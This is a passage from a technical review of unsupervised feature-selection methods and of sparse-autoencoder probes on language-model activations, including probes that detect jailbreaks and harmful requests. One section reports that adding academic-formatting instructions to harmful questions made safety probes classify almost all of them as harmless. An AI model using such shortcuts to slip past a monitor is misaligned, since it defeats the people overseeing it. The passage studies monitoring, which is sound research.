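$$p=\frac{\varepsilon\,(n_{\mathrm{in}}+n_{\mathrm{hid}})}{n_{\mathrm{in}}\,n_{\mathrm{hid}}}$$

where $n_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{hid}}$ are the numbers of inputs and hidden units, and Atashgahi and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 13. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image. The formula gives it about 23,000 connections to the hidden layer, or 3% of the possible 784,000.

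After each pass through the training data, the program deletes the fifth of the positive weights and the fifth of the negative weights that are closest to zero. It then adds the same number of new connections in random places. A new connection that helps to rebuild the table tends to grow and survive later rounds, while one that doesn't help stays small and soon disappears. The number of connections never changes, but more of the total weight ends up on some columns than on others. QuickSelection ranks column $i$ by its strength, the sum of the sizes of its remaining weights:

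$$s_i=\sum_{j}|W_{ij}|$$

A column with three connections of weight 0.9, −0.6 and 0.2 has a strength of 1.7. On MNIST the strengths are random at first, but within ten passes the strongest pixels are in the middle of the image, where the digits are.

In QuickSelection's autoencoder, "sparse" describes the connections, which are kept few to save computation. The hidden units use a sigmoid function, which never outputs exactly zero, so all 1,000 are active on every row. In an SAE for a language model, every latent is connected to every coordinate of the activation, which takes about 13 million encoder weights in the GPT-2 Small example from O'Neill and colleagues. Only a few latents are non-zero on any one token, and this sparsity is meant to separate concepts. Running QuickSelection on a table of activations would return a list of coordinates that each still mix many concepts, so its results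 can't show whether an SAE's latents are better candidates than the original columns.

### A selection layer that hardens

Abid, Balin and Zou (2019), in *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction*, put the choice of columns into the network's first layer. To get $k$ columns, the analyst gives this layer $k$ units. Each unit starts as a blend of all the columns and ends as a single one. During training, the weight of column $j$ in a unit's blend is

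$$m_j=\frac{\exp\big((\log\alpha_j+g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big((\log\alpha_l+g_l)/T\big)}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the unit's learned preference for column $j$, $g_j$ is a fresh random number that makes the unit try different blends, and $T$ is a temperature. The weights always add up to 1. Suppose there are two columns and $\log\alpha_j+g_j$ is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. At a temperature of 10, the first column gets 52% of the weight. At a temperature of 1 it gets 73%, and at 0.01 it gets practically everything.

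The blend is needed because gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice. Abid and colleagues lower the temperature gradually from 10 to 0.01. If it stays high, the units never settle on single columns, and if it starts low, they get stuck on poor ones. After training, each unit returns the column with its largest $\alpha_j$, and a decoder rebuilds the whole table from the selected columns.

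Two units can pick the same column because nothing makes them choose different ones. The published version of *Concrete Autoencoders* also warns that separate runs may select different columns.

This selector suits problems where the goal is to rebuild the data. Measuring every gene in a sample is expensive, so biologists often measure about a thousand "landmark" genes and estimate the rest. Abid and colleagues trained a concrete autoencoder on a dataset of 112,171 samples and 10,463 genes, and had it choose 943 genes, the same number as the landmarks in their data. Estimates from the chosen genes had about 3% less error than estimates from the landmarks, and choosing only 750 genes worked roughly as well as using all the landmarks. Only 90 genes were on both lists. Very different sets of genes can evidently rebuild the rest about equally well, so being chosen is weak evidence that a gene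 is important.

### How they compared with classical methods

Atashgahi and colleagues tested QuickSelection on eight datasets. Without seeing any labels, each method chose 50 columns from each dataset, or 20 from Madelon, an artificial dataset in which only 20 of the 500 columns are informative. They then trained a variant of the random forest classifier on the chosen columns and measured its accuracy on held-out rows.

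Two of the methods compared with QuickSelection were classical. The Laplacian score ranks columns higher when their values change little between similar rows. Multi-cluster feature selection (MCFS) uses a LASSO-style penalty to select columns that preserve the clusters in the data. The dense autoencoder in the table below has the same hidden layer and ranking rule as QuickSelection but is fully connected. The figures are percentages of correct classifications, and those for QuickSelection are after 100 training passes.

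| Dataset | Laplacian score | MCFS | Concrete autoencoder | Dense autoencoder | QuickSelection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed objects (COIL-20) | 89.8 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Spoken letters (ISOLET) | 83.0 | 79.5 | 89.8 | 81.6 | 89.0 |
| Phone sensors (HAR) | 86.4 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 87.4 | 90.2 |
| Madelon | 91.4 | 81.7 | 87.5 | 53.5 | 90.3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 20.7 | 88.7 | 95.4 | 68.8 | 93.5 |
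| Smokers' genes (SMK) | 71.6 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| Tumour genes (GLA) | 71.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| Posts about PCs or Macs (PCMAC) | 50.4 | 55.5 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

A classical method did about as well as QuickSelection on four of the eight datasets. MCFS was within half a point of it on the photographed objects and tied with it on the smokers' genes, and the Laplacian score was slightly ahead on Madelon. On the tumour genes, a classical method trailed by 1.6 points, but the test set had only 36 samples, so each sample counted for 2.8 points. QuickSelection and the concrete autoencoder clearly beat the classical methods on the spoken letters and the digits, although the dense autoencoder did worse than a classical method on both.

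The experimenters also grouped the rows into clusters using only the chosen columns, and checked how well the clusters matched the true classes. MCFS did best on three datasets. It scored 67.0% on the photographed objects (QuickSelection scored 60.2%), 62.4% on the phone sensors (54.6%) and 65.8% on the tumour genes (59.5%). On the digits, QuickSelection scored 48.3% and MCFS 35.2%.

Like Passemiers and colleagues, the experimenters included no baseline of randomly chosen columns.

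QuickSelection and the concrete autoencoder were about equally accurate overall, so they differed mainly in how much computation they needed. On the four smaller datasets (the objects, letters, sensors and Madelon), QuickSelection on one processor core was at least four times as fast as the concrete autoencoder on a graphics processor. One run of QuickSelection also ranks every column, while the concrete autoencoder needs a new run for each number of columns to select.

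The classical methods often used even less energy. Atashgahi and colleagues estimated energy use by multiplying each running time by the hardware's maximum power. By this estimate, the Laplacian score used the least energy on every dataset except MNIST, where a ten-pass version of QuickSelection did.

The classical methods need a lot of memory on MNIST because they compare every image with every other. A table of similarities between the 60,000 training images has 3.6 billion entries and takes up about 29 GB at eight bytes per entry. The Laplacian score needed 56 GB of memory and MCFS needed 85 GB. Using a tenth of the images would shrink the table to a hundredth of its size but might reduce accuracy.

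QuickSelection adds its new connections at random, so an informative column may not get them until later in training. In *Where to Pay Attention in Sparse Training for Feature Selection?*, Sokar, Atashgahi and colleagues (2022) direct connections towards promising columns early in training, aiming to find the informative ones in fewer steps. They judge a column by combining its strength with how sensitive the reconstruction error is to the network's output for that column.

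Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method and dataset. On the spoken letters, Abid and colleagues report 68.5% for the concrete autoencoder, while Atashgahi and colleagues report 89.8%. Both teams kept 50 columns and used the same kind of classifier, so the gap probably comes from other details of the set-up.

### Rebuilding the table or predicting the outcome

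None of these autoencoders uses the outcome to choose columns. The small table below shows why that matters. Columns A1, A2 and A3 are near-copies of one another and are unrelated to the label. Column B is independent of them and determines the label.

| A1 | A2 | A3 | B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −1 | no |
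| −1 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 1 | yes |
| −1 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1.1 | −0.9 | 1 | yes |
| −1 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1 | no |

Suppose we can keep only one column. If we keep A1, we can estimate A2 and A3 from it with a mean squared error of 0.01 each. A1 doesn't help us estimate B, so we guess B's average of 0, with an error of 1. The total error is 1.02. If we keep B, we have to guess all three A columns, and the total is 3.02. An autoencoder should therefore keep one of the A columns, although it predicts the label no better than chance. Any filter that uses the labels would keep B, which predicts the label perfectly.

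The conflict disappears when the method can keep two columns. Keeping A1 and B leaves an error of only 0.02, while keeping two of the A columns leaves an error of at least 1 because B is missing. A rebuilding method will keep an independent column if its limit on columns allows it. The conflict returns when there are many independent columns and the method can keep only a few.

This was the situation in four of the five planted tables of Passemiers and colleagues, where the columns were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Each has a variance of 1/12, and no column helps to estimate another. Keeping $k$ of $d$ columns therefore leaves an expected error of

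$$\frac{d-k}{12}$$

whichever columns they are. In the widest RING table, every pair of columns is equally good for rebuilding, and only one pair determines the outcome. The concrete autoencoder had no basis for preferring that pair, so a score near chance is what we should expect. Labels alone would not necessarily have fixed this, since FSNet, which uses a similar selection layer together with labels, scored near chance as well.

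Madelon is easier for a method without labels because its informative columns are related to one another. Of its 500 columns, five carry the signal, 15 are linear combinations of those five, and 480 are noise. Ideally, any five linearly independent informative columns are enough to rebuild all 20, whereas a noise column is useful only for rebuilding itself. An autoencoder can therefore find the signal by selecting columns that help rebuild others.

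Redundancy also explains why ranking columns can work better here than searching for the best set. Once a set has five informative columns, a sixth adds nothing to the reconstruction, but adding a noise column allows that column to be reconstructed. A method that chose the best 20 columns for reconstruction would therefore include 15 noise columns. QuickSelection scores each column's connections separately and doesn't penalize overlap, so all 20 informative columns can rank highly. The classifier was most accurate when Atashgahi and colleagues removed the 480 lowest-ranked columns, and its accuracy fell to chance when they removed the 20 highest-ranked.

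In real text, by contrast, the words that help to rebuild the rest of a post may not be the ones that distinguish its topic. The PCMAC dataset has 3,289 columns, and the task is to tell posts about PCs from posts about Macs. Without labels, the five selectors compared earlier reached at most 59.9% accuracy on this task, where guessing gives about 50%.

### Deeper networks and labelled data

One possible remedy is a deeper autoencoder that can capture more complicated relations between columns. Hassanieh and Chehade (2024), in *Selective Deep Autoencoder for Unsupervised Feature Selection*, train one in two stages. They first train a deep autoencoder on all the columns and save the code $\hat V$ that it computes for each row. They then put a non-negative weight in front of each column and retrain the encoder $f$ to produce the same codes:

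$$\min_{w\ge 0,\ \theta}\ \lVert \hat V-f(XW,\theta)\rVert^2+\gamma_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\gamma_2\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here $X$ is the table, $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the column weights $w$, and $\theta$ is the encoder's own weights. Like the LASSO penalty, the last term pushes the weights of unneeded columns to zero. The middle term keeps the encoder from enlarging its own weights to make up for tiny column weights. The number of columns kept depends on $\gamma_2$, so the analyst doesn't have to fix it in advance.

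On simulated data with 28 columns, all derived from four basic ones, the method kept four columns. It rebuilt the table from them far more accurately than the fractal autoencoder, a shallower method, did from five. Hassanieh and Chehade also tested it on three real datasets, but took the results for the competing methods from an earlier paper by Wu and Cheng. They give no figures for time, memory or energy.

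Their results for the Mice Protein data, which record the levels of 77 proteins in mice, show that the two aims differ in practice. UDFS, a non-neural method, uses a penalty to select columns that separate nearby groups of rows.

| Method | Error in rebuilding the table | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UDFS | 0.009 | 65.1 |
| Fractal autoencoder | 0.014 | 87.8 |
| Selective deep autoencoder | 0.026 | 94.4 |
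| Concrete autoencoder | 0.032 | 66.9 |

UDFS rebuilt the table best but had the lowest classification accuracy of the four, so rebuilding well clearly didn't guarantee good classification. Its lead in rebuilding is uncertain because its error varied a lot between runs. On the other two datasets, spoken letters and handwritten digits, the selective deep autoencoder was slightly less accurate than the fractal autoencoder, so the extra depth did not help everywhere.

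Abid and colleagues had reported an even sharper split between reconstruction and classification on the same mouse data. The concrete autoencoder rebuilt the table much better than the other selectors they tested, but its columns gave a classification accuracy of only 13.4%, close to guessing among the eight classes. The other selectors were all close to guessing too. Wu and Cheng later measured 66.9% for the same method, so the low figure probably has more to do with the experimental set-up than with the columns.

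The more direct remedy is to train on the labels. *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* (Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps QuickSelection's way of dropping and regrowing connections but replaces the autoencoder with a classifier. On PCMAC, ranking the columns by connection strength gave 86.8%, compared with 58.0% for the original QuickSelection. Some of the gain may come from keeping 100 columns instead of 50 and evaluating them with a different classifier. The LASSO, which also uses labels, reached only 66.1% in the same tests, so using labels doesn't guarantee a good selection.

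They also tried a second ranking, based on how strongly the network's outputs respond to each column over all of training. With this ranking, the sparse classifier was the most accurate of four methods on seven of 18 datasets. LassoNet was best on ten, and the plain LASSO on one, a prostate gene dataset. The LASSO also beat the sparse classifier on a second gene dataset, by 85.7% to 83.4%, but both gene datasets have fewer than 200 samples.

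On average, the sparse classifier needed 88% fewer arithmetic operations than LassoNet. This is a theoretical count, and the time saved may be smaller because current hardware handles scattered connections poorly.

A dense network sometimes chose better columns than a sparse one. In 2020, Atashgahi and colleagues attributed the poor results of two other autoencoders on Madelon to their dense layers, which they said also learn the noise. But when Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues used labels, a dense network's columns gave 81.5% on Madelon and the sparse network's gave 76.6%, so dense layers cannot be the whole explanation for the earlier results.

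## Classifying 113 text datasets from a model's activations

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers do better with the new columns an SAE builds than with the original ones. Using 113 text datasets, they trained some classifiers on SAE latents and others directly on a language model's activations, then evaluated both on held-out texts.

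A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes, which are limited to a few of a model's neurons. By limiting a probe to one neuron, they found individual neurons that tracked a recognizable concept. Kantamneni and colleagues reused some of Gurnee's datasets and applied the same idea to latents.

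### A filter on learned columns

Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model from 2024, and SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public suite that Google had already trained. The task in each dataset is to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, a sentence is grammatical, a place is in Manhattan, or a tweet is happy. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long.

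For each text, the experimenters took the activation of the last token, where the model can gather information from everything before it. They used layer 20, where the probes on raw activations did best. An SAE then turned the activation into about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents, and a simple filter ranked them by

$$D_j=\Big|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i\in T_1}h_{ij}-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i\in T_0}h_{ij}\Big|$$

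where $h_{ij}$ is the value of latent $j$ on text $i$, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training texts with and without the concept. This is the difference of means, taken one latent at a time. The filter kept the top 16 or 128 latents. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then learned weights for them under the LASSO's L1 penalty.

The formula ignores how much a latent varies within each class, so a latent with large, erratic values can outrank one whose smaller values separate the classes cleanly. This probably matters little in practice. In a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results whether they chose latents with this ranking or with an L1 regression.

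The competing probes used all the raw coordinates. The five kinds were logistic regression with a ridge-style penalty, regression on principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each had ten settings to choose from.

Using an SAE that somebody else has trained adds little computation. Gemma's activations have 3,584 coordinates, so a linear probe on one activation takes 3,584 multiplications, while encoding it into 131,072 latents takes about 470 million. But after the filter has picked 16 latents, a user can compute only those 16, so nearly all the computation goes into training the SAE.

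### The quiver of arrows

With 113 datasets and many SAEs, some SAE probe will beat the baselines somewhere by luck. Anyone who picks the winner by looking at the test results will credit the SAE with that luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a test they call the quiver of arrows. They imagine a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and uses it on new texts. The question is whether this person does better when SAE probes are among the options:

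$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUC}^{\mathrm{test}}_{P\,\cup\,S}-\mathrm{AUC}^{\mathrm{test}}_{P}$$

Here $P$ is the set of baseline methods and $S$ is the set of SAE probes. Each term is the test AUC of whichever method in the set had the best validation AUC.

Adding an SAE probe to the methods a practitioner chooses from can lower the test AUC. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.89. The practitioner picks the SAE probe for its higher validation AUC and loses 0.01 on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once creates more chances for this mistake. They also compared SAE probes with logistic regression directly, without the quiver, and the SAE probes still did worse on average.

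| Condition | What the experimenters varied | Comparison | Average result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Nothing (up to 1,024 training texts) | Quiver | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | Quiver | No gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | Quiver | No gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain |
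| Shifted data | Test texts altered in eight tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

With ample data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and test AUC fell slightly on average. This was expected, since an SAE's code loses some of the information in the activation. The experimenters hoped SAE probes would do better in the harder conditions. With only 20 examples, a probe on 3,584 raw coordinates can easily fit noise, as the networks did on tables of decoys, and a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to do so.

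There was a similar reason to expect an advantage with wrong labels. If the classes are balanced and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are flipped at random, the expected difference of means for every latent shrinks by the same factor:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\mu_1+\varepsilon\mu_0-\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mu_0+\varepsilon\mu_1\big]=(1-2\varepsilon)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the latent's true averages with and without the concept. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the differences halve but the ranking stays the same, apart from sampling noise. The same arithmetic protects a difference of means computed on raw coordinates, however, so it gives the SAE no special advantage.

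The practitioner chose SAE probes fairly often in the harder conditions, on up to 40 datasets. In the smallest samples, these choices are little evidence that SAE probes were better, because several methods had perfect validation scores and the experimenters broke ties in favour of the SAE. The experimenters couldn't use the quiver for wrong labels or shifted data, because the validation data no longer resemble the test data in those conditions.

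The core results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with a separately trained set of SAEs, although SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets. Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs had slightly better probing performance, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

### "Living room" in French

The shifted data included three tasks that changed the language of the test texts. In one, a probe had to tell whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single latent, which an automatic labelling system described as responding to mentions of living rooms or parlours, did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on texts translated into French.

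If a latent responds to a share $f$ of the positive texts and to none of the negative ones, its AUC is $0.5+f/2$, because ties count as half. An AUC of 0.64 then corresponds to $f=0.28$, so such a latent would miss about seven in ten of the living-room texts. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one.

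Another possible explanation was that the probe relied on irrelevant latents that happened to predict the English labels. To test this, one language model described the top eight latents in each of three shifted tasks, another ranked the descriptions by relevance, and the lower-ranked latents were dropped. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on a task about whether a sentence answers a question, but didn't help on the third task, recognizing politicians. These gains were much smaller than the loss from the shift, so most of the loss came from the relevant latents themselves.

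The descriptions also poorly predicted which latents would transfer. The latent ranked last for the living-room task was described as responding to laboratory equipment, yet it had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts, at 0.648. Either the description was wrong or the French test contained a shortcut.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic had the opposite result. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained probes to flag harmful questions about biological weapons. They tested the probes on questions translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or written in base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. A probe on latents had an AUC of 0.96 on these questions, compared with 0.90 for a probe on raw activations.

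Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE mostly on biology text, whereas Gemma Scope's SAEs are general-purpose. The Anthropic probe could also combine many latents, while the living-room result concerns just one. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested them separately. Bricken and colleagues studied a single topic and ask readers to treat their results as preliminary.

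### A win that depended on pooling

Bricken and colleagues also found that latents matched or slightly beat raw activations on untranslated synthetic test sets, but raw activations did better on a further set labelled "human". The gains on synthetic data depended on pooling, which combines values from all the tokens in a text. The researchers took each latent's highest value in the text.

Taking the maximum suits latents well. A latent for dangerous germs is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether the subject came up at all. A raw coordinate mixes many concepts, so its maximum may come from an unrelated word. Bricken and colleagues pooled latents and raw coordinates in the same way, which favours latents.

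Kantamneni and colleagues checked how much this mattered. When both sides used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could pool and the baselines still couldn't, they won on 19.6%. Then the experimenters gave the baselines a way of pooling that suits raw activations:

$$\mathrm{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{\exp(x_t\cdot q)}{\sum_s\exp(x_s\cdot q)}$$

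Here $x_t$ is the activation of token $t$, and training adjusts the vectors $q$ and $v$. The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines what the probe reads from it. If $x_t\cdot q$ is 0 for two tokens and 3 for a third, the third gets 91% of the weight. This attention probe's pooling rule comes from the attention mechanism inside language models, and the probe has only 7,168 weights for Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7% when the baselines included the attention probe and both sides could use either pooling or the last token.

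These percentages rest on small numbers. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 datasets, but their detailed results list only 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. A few of the tasks show the pattern, in AUC:

| Task | Raw activations, last token | SAE latents, pooled | Raw activations, attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
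| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Everyday physics | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.903 |

In the first two columns, latents do better on four of these five tasks, but the attention probe beats them on two of those four and nearly ties them on a third. The sample also contains many easy tasks. On 21 of the 46, logistic regression on the last token already had an AUC of at least 0.99, which left almost no room for improvement.

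The same mismatch affects the more favourable results of Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), harmful requests and toxic language. They summed each latent over all the tokens, set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to all the latents. These probes had F1 scores above 0.8. They usually beat both a probe on the raw activation of the last token, which couldn't pool information across tokens, and a baseline that counted words and gave more weight to rare ones.

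The word-count baseline uses the whole text, so beating it shows that the latents contain information beyond vocabulary. The comparison with raw activations is harder to interpret, because it changes both the variables and the number of tokens available to the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that converting pooled latents to zeros and ones made results worse on their own datasets. This wasn't an exact replication, since they took maximums instead of sums and kept 128 latents instead of all of them. An attention probe on Gallifant's own datasets would more directly separate the effect of the variables from the effect of the number of tokens.

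Gallifant and colleagues also tested how to select latents, using toxic text in several languages. Probes on all the latents reached the highest individual scores, but probes on only the 10 to 50 latents with the largest difference of means scored higher on average across all combinations of training and test language, and their scores varied less. Training in English and testing in another language reduced F1 by 15–20% compared with training in that language, so the latents carried some information across languages, but far from all of it.

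### One latent and the mislabelled sentences

The best result for SAEs in the study of 113 datasets came from CoLA, a standard collection of sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or not. One latent, from an SAE with about a million latents, responded to ungrammatical text and had an AUC of 0.76. When Kantamneni and colleagues checked the sentences where the latent did not match the labels, many of the labels seemed wrong. For instance, "He will can go" was labeled grammatical.

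Three language models relabelled 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority label was taken as correct. By this standard, a quarter of the original labels were wrong. A probe on raw activations, a probe on 128 latents, the single latent and the original labels all had about the same accuracy against the new labels. On the sentences whose original labels were wrong, the single latent did best, followed by the probe on 128 latents, with the probe on raw activations well behind.

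A plausible reason is that the wrong labels had little influence on the single latent. The SAE trained without labels, and the experimenters used them only to pick this latent and set its threshold. The raw probe adjusted thousands of weights to fit the labels, including the wrong ones. But if the overall accuracies were equal, the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. There are three times as many of these, so a loss of 10 points on them would cancel a gain of 30 points on the mislabelled sentences.

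The new labels are also open to doubt. The language models labeled "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" as unacceptable, although it is unusual but correct English. If the models mislabel rare constructions as errors, their labels may agree with a latent that does the same. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with only 13% of CoLA's labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found that they could have discovered the labelling problem without an SAE. Of the sentences labelled grammatical, those that the raw probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical were also mostly ungrammatical. They could also have found a punctuation difference in a dataset of human and AI-written text without an SAE. A latent that responds to punctuation separated the two kinds of text with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones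 in a space. When they ran the raw probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels, who led the experiments, still regard this kind of work as the best current case for SAEs. Finding the problem was much quicker with the SAE because public websites already offer descriptions and examples for many latents. Kantamneni and Engels also doubt that the raw probe would reveal a shortcut that ranked only second or third in importance to it. A probe has one direction, and its top examples mainly show what dominates that direction.

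Bricken and colleagues exploited a shortcut of this kind. One of their latents responded to instructions about academic formatting, which mostly accompanied harmless questions in the training data. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful questions, both the latent-based and raw probes classified almost all of them as harmless. To see whether raw activations could suggest an equally good attack, they looked at the texts that most strongly activated the raw probe's most heavily weighted coordinates. These texts led them to try adding phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which rarely worked. This baseline was again weak, because they didn't search for texts that the whole raw probe scored as harmless. Kantamneni and colleagues did something close to that search.

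### Nearly perfect probes for harmful requests

In the Google DeepMind work, Smith and colleagues put more effort into the SAE side than into the baseline. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised with jailbreaks that the probe had not seen in training. They added harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters without answering it. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the unfamiliar test set had 3,850.

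An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit the training set, but about 20 together could. They were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The experimenters had expected a few clean concepts to generalize better than a dense direction.

They then tried to improve the SAEs by training new ones on conversations, giving the existing ones extra training on conversations, and resetting some latents so they could learn new concepts. The extra training closed about half the gap, and the variations made little further difference.

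Part of the remaining gap came from information that the SAE discarded. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, which avoids choosing latents. Compared with a probe on the original activation, its AUC was only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar set of new jailbreaks. With the extra training, that second difference was 0.039.

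They suggest several other reasons for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly. The SAE may also represent shortcuts as neatly as the real signal, in which case making the probe sparse would not favor the signal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

SAEs helped clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The experimenters removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, so the raw probe benefited too. Without the cleaning, it might have relied on those differences and generalized less well.

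The DeepMind team decided to give SAE research a lower priority for now. Smith and colleagues say they wouldn't have done so based on their own probing results alone. They also cite the study of 113 datasets and negative results on other tasks, including steering results from the AxBench benchmark.

### Whether probing is a fair test

One objection in the comments on Kantamneni and Engels's article is that every task used layer 20. A concept that a few latents might capture at layer 12 could be spread over many latents at layer 20. A probe on all the raw coordinates is less affected by a poor choice of layer because it can combine many weak clues. According to the reply, this somewhat favours the baselines but probably doesn't make a big difference. Letting the practitioner choose among layers as well as methods would settle the question.

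The other objection is that even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe on the raw activations. Suppose each latent matched exactly one of the model's concepts and the SAE rebuilt every activation without error. A linear probe on the raw coordinates could learn any direction that a weighted sum of latents can express, so with enough data the SAE would not improve classification. It would instead be useful for showing how the model works, or for finding concepts that nobody had thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues concede much of this, and propose testing probes on small models whose true concepts are known, such as models trained on board games. Real SAEs also fall well short of this ideal, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* questions whether they even beat random dictionaries.

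Neither objection rescues the claim that current SAEs make better classifiers when labels are available.

### Choosing examples for a prompt

In September 2026, *PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues) reported a more favourable result on a task in which the variables guide a search. It used SAE latents to choose demonstrations, the worked examples included in a prompt. Language models often do better with a few demonstrations, but the choice of demonstrations matters a lot.

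They started with 64 labelled questions and tried 32 random sets of demonstrations on each. For every set, they measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer relative to the most likely wrong one, and recorded the average value of each latent over the prompt. They then compared the sets in pairs and scored each latent by

$$S_j=\frac{\sum \Delta U\,\Delta A_j}{n\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta A_j)+\varepsilon}}$$

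where $\Delta U$ is the difference in usefulness between the two sets, $\Delta A_j$ is the difference in latent $j$, $n$ is the number of pairs and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is close to a correlation, so the method is essentially a classical filter applied to latents. For Gemma 2 2B, it kept the 512 highest and 512 lowest scores. To answer a new question, it looked for demonstrations that resembled the question on those latents, blended this with similarity across all the latents, and avoided demonstrations that were too alike.

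Hao and colleagues then replaced the latents with principal components or raw coordinates and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The figures are percentages of correct answers with four demonstrations.

| Task | SAE latents | Principal components | Raw coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 85.9 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| Restaurant reviews | 77.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| Laptop reviews | 77.3 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
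| Emotions in dialogue | 68.4 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| Average | 77.3 | 73.9 | 73.4 |

The latents performed best on all four tasks, by an average of 3.5 points over principal components and 4.0 over raw coordinates. All three versions averaged over the same tokens, so this comparison doesn't have the pooling problem.

Leaving the procedure unchanged may still have favoured the latents, because its settings affected the results a good deal. When Hao and colleagues changed the weight on overall similarity from 0.3 to 0.1, the average for the latents fell from 77.3 to 74.6, a drop equal to most of their lead. The researchers tuned the settings on validation data, but don't report doing so separately for the raw coordinates. Keeping 1,024 variables is also a much stricter selection for the latents, where it is 6% of the SAE's 16,384, than it would be for the raw coordinates, where it would be 44% of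 the model's 2,304.

The choice of latents had a small effect. In a simpler version that ignored overall similarity, the selected latents averaged 73.5% and randomly chosen latents averaged 72.1%. Results varied with the random sample of questions and demonstrations used to score the latents. Over three repeats with Gemma 2 2B, the standard deviation ranged from 0.6 to 2.6 across the benchmarks.

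Hao and colleagues included one competing method that learns from the model's feedback without an SAE. It trains a neural network to retrieve useful demonstrations, and it learned from 128 labelled questions instead of 64. It averaged 77.27% on the four classification tasks, against 77.34% for the latents. On school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, the latents scored 54.7% and the competing method 44.5%. But choosing demonstrations at random scored 49.2% there, so the competing method did worse than random selection and is a poor baseline for that task.

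Scoring the latents for Gemma 2 2B took 7 to 15 minutes per classification dataset on one graphics processor, with an existing SAE. That much computation let the latents match a trained retriever with half the labelled questions.

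## Detecting and steering named concepts

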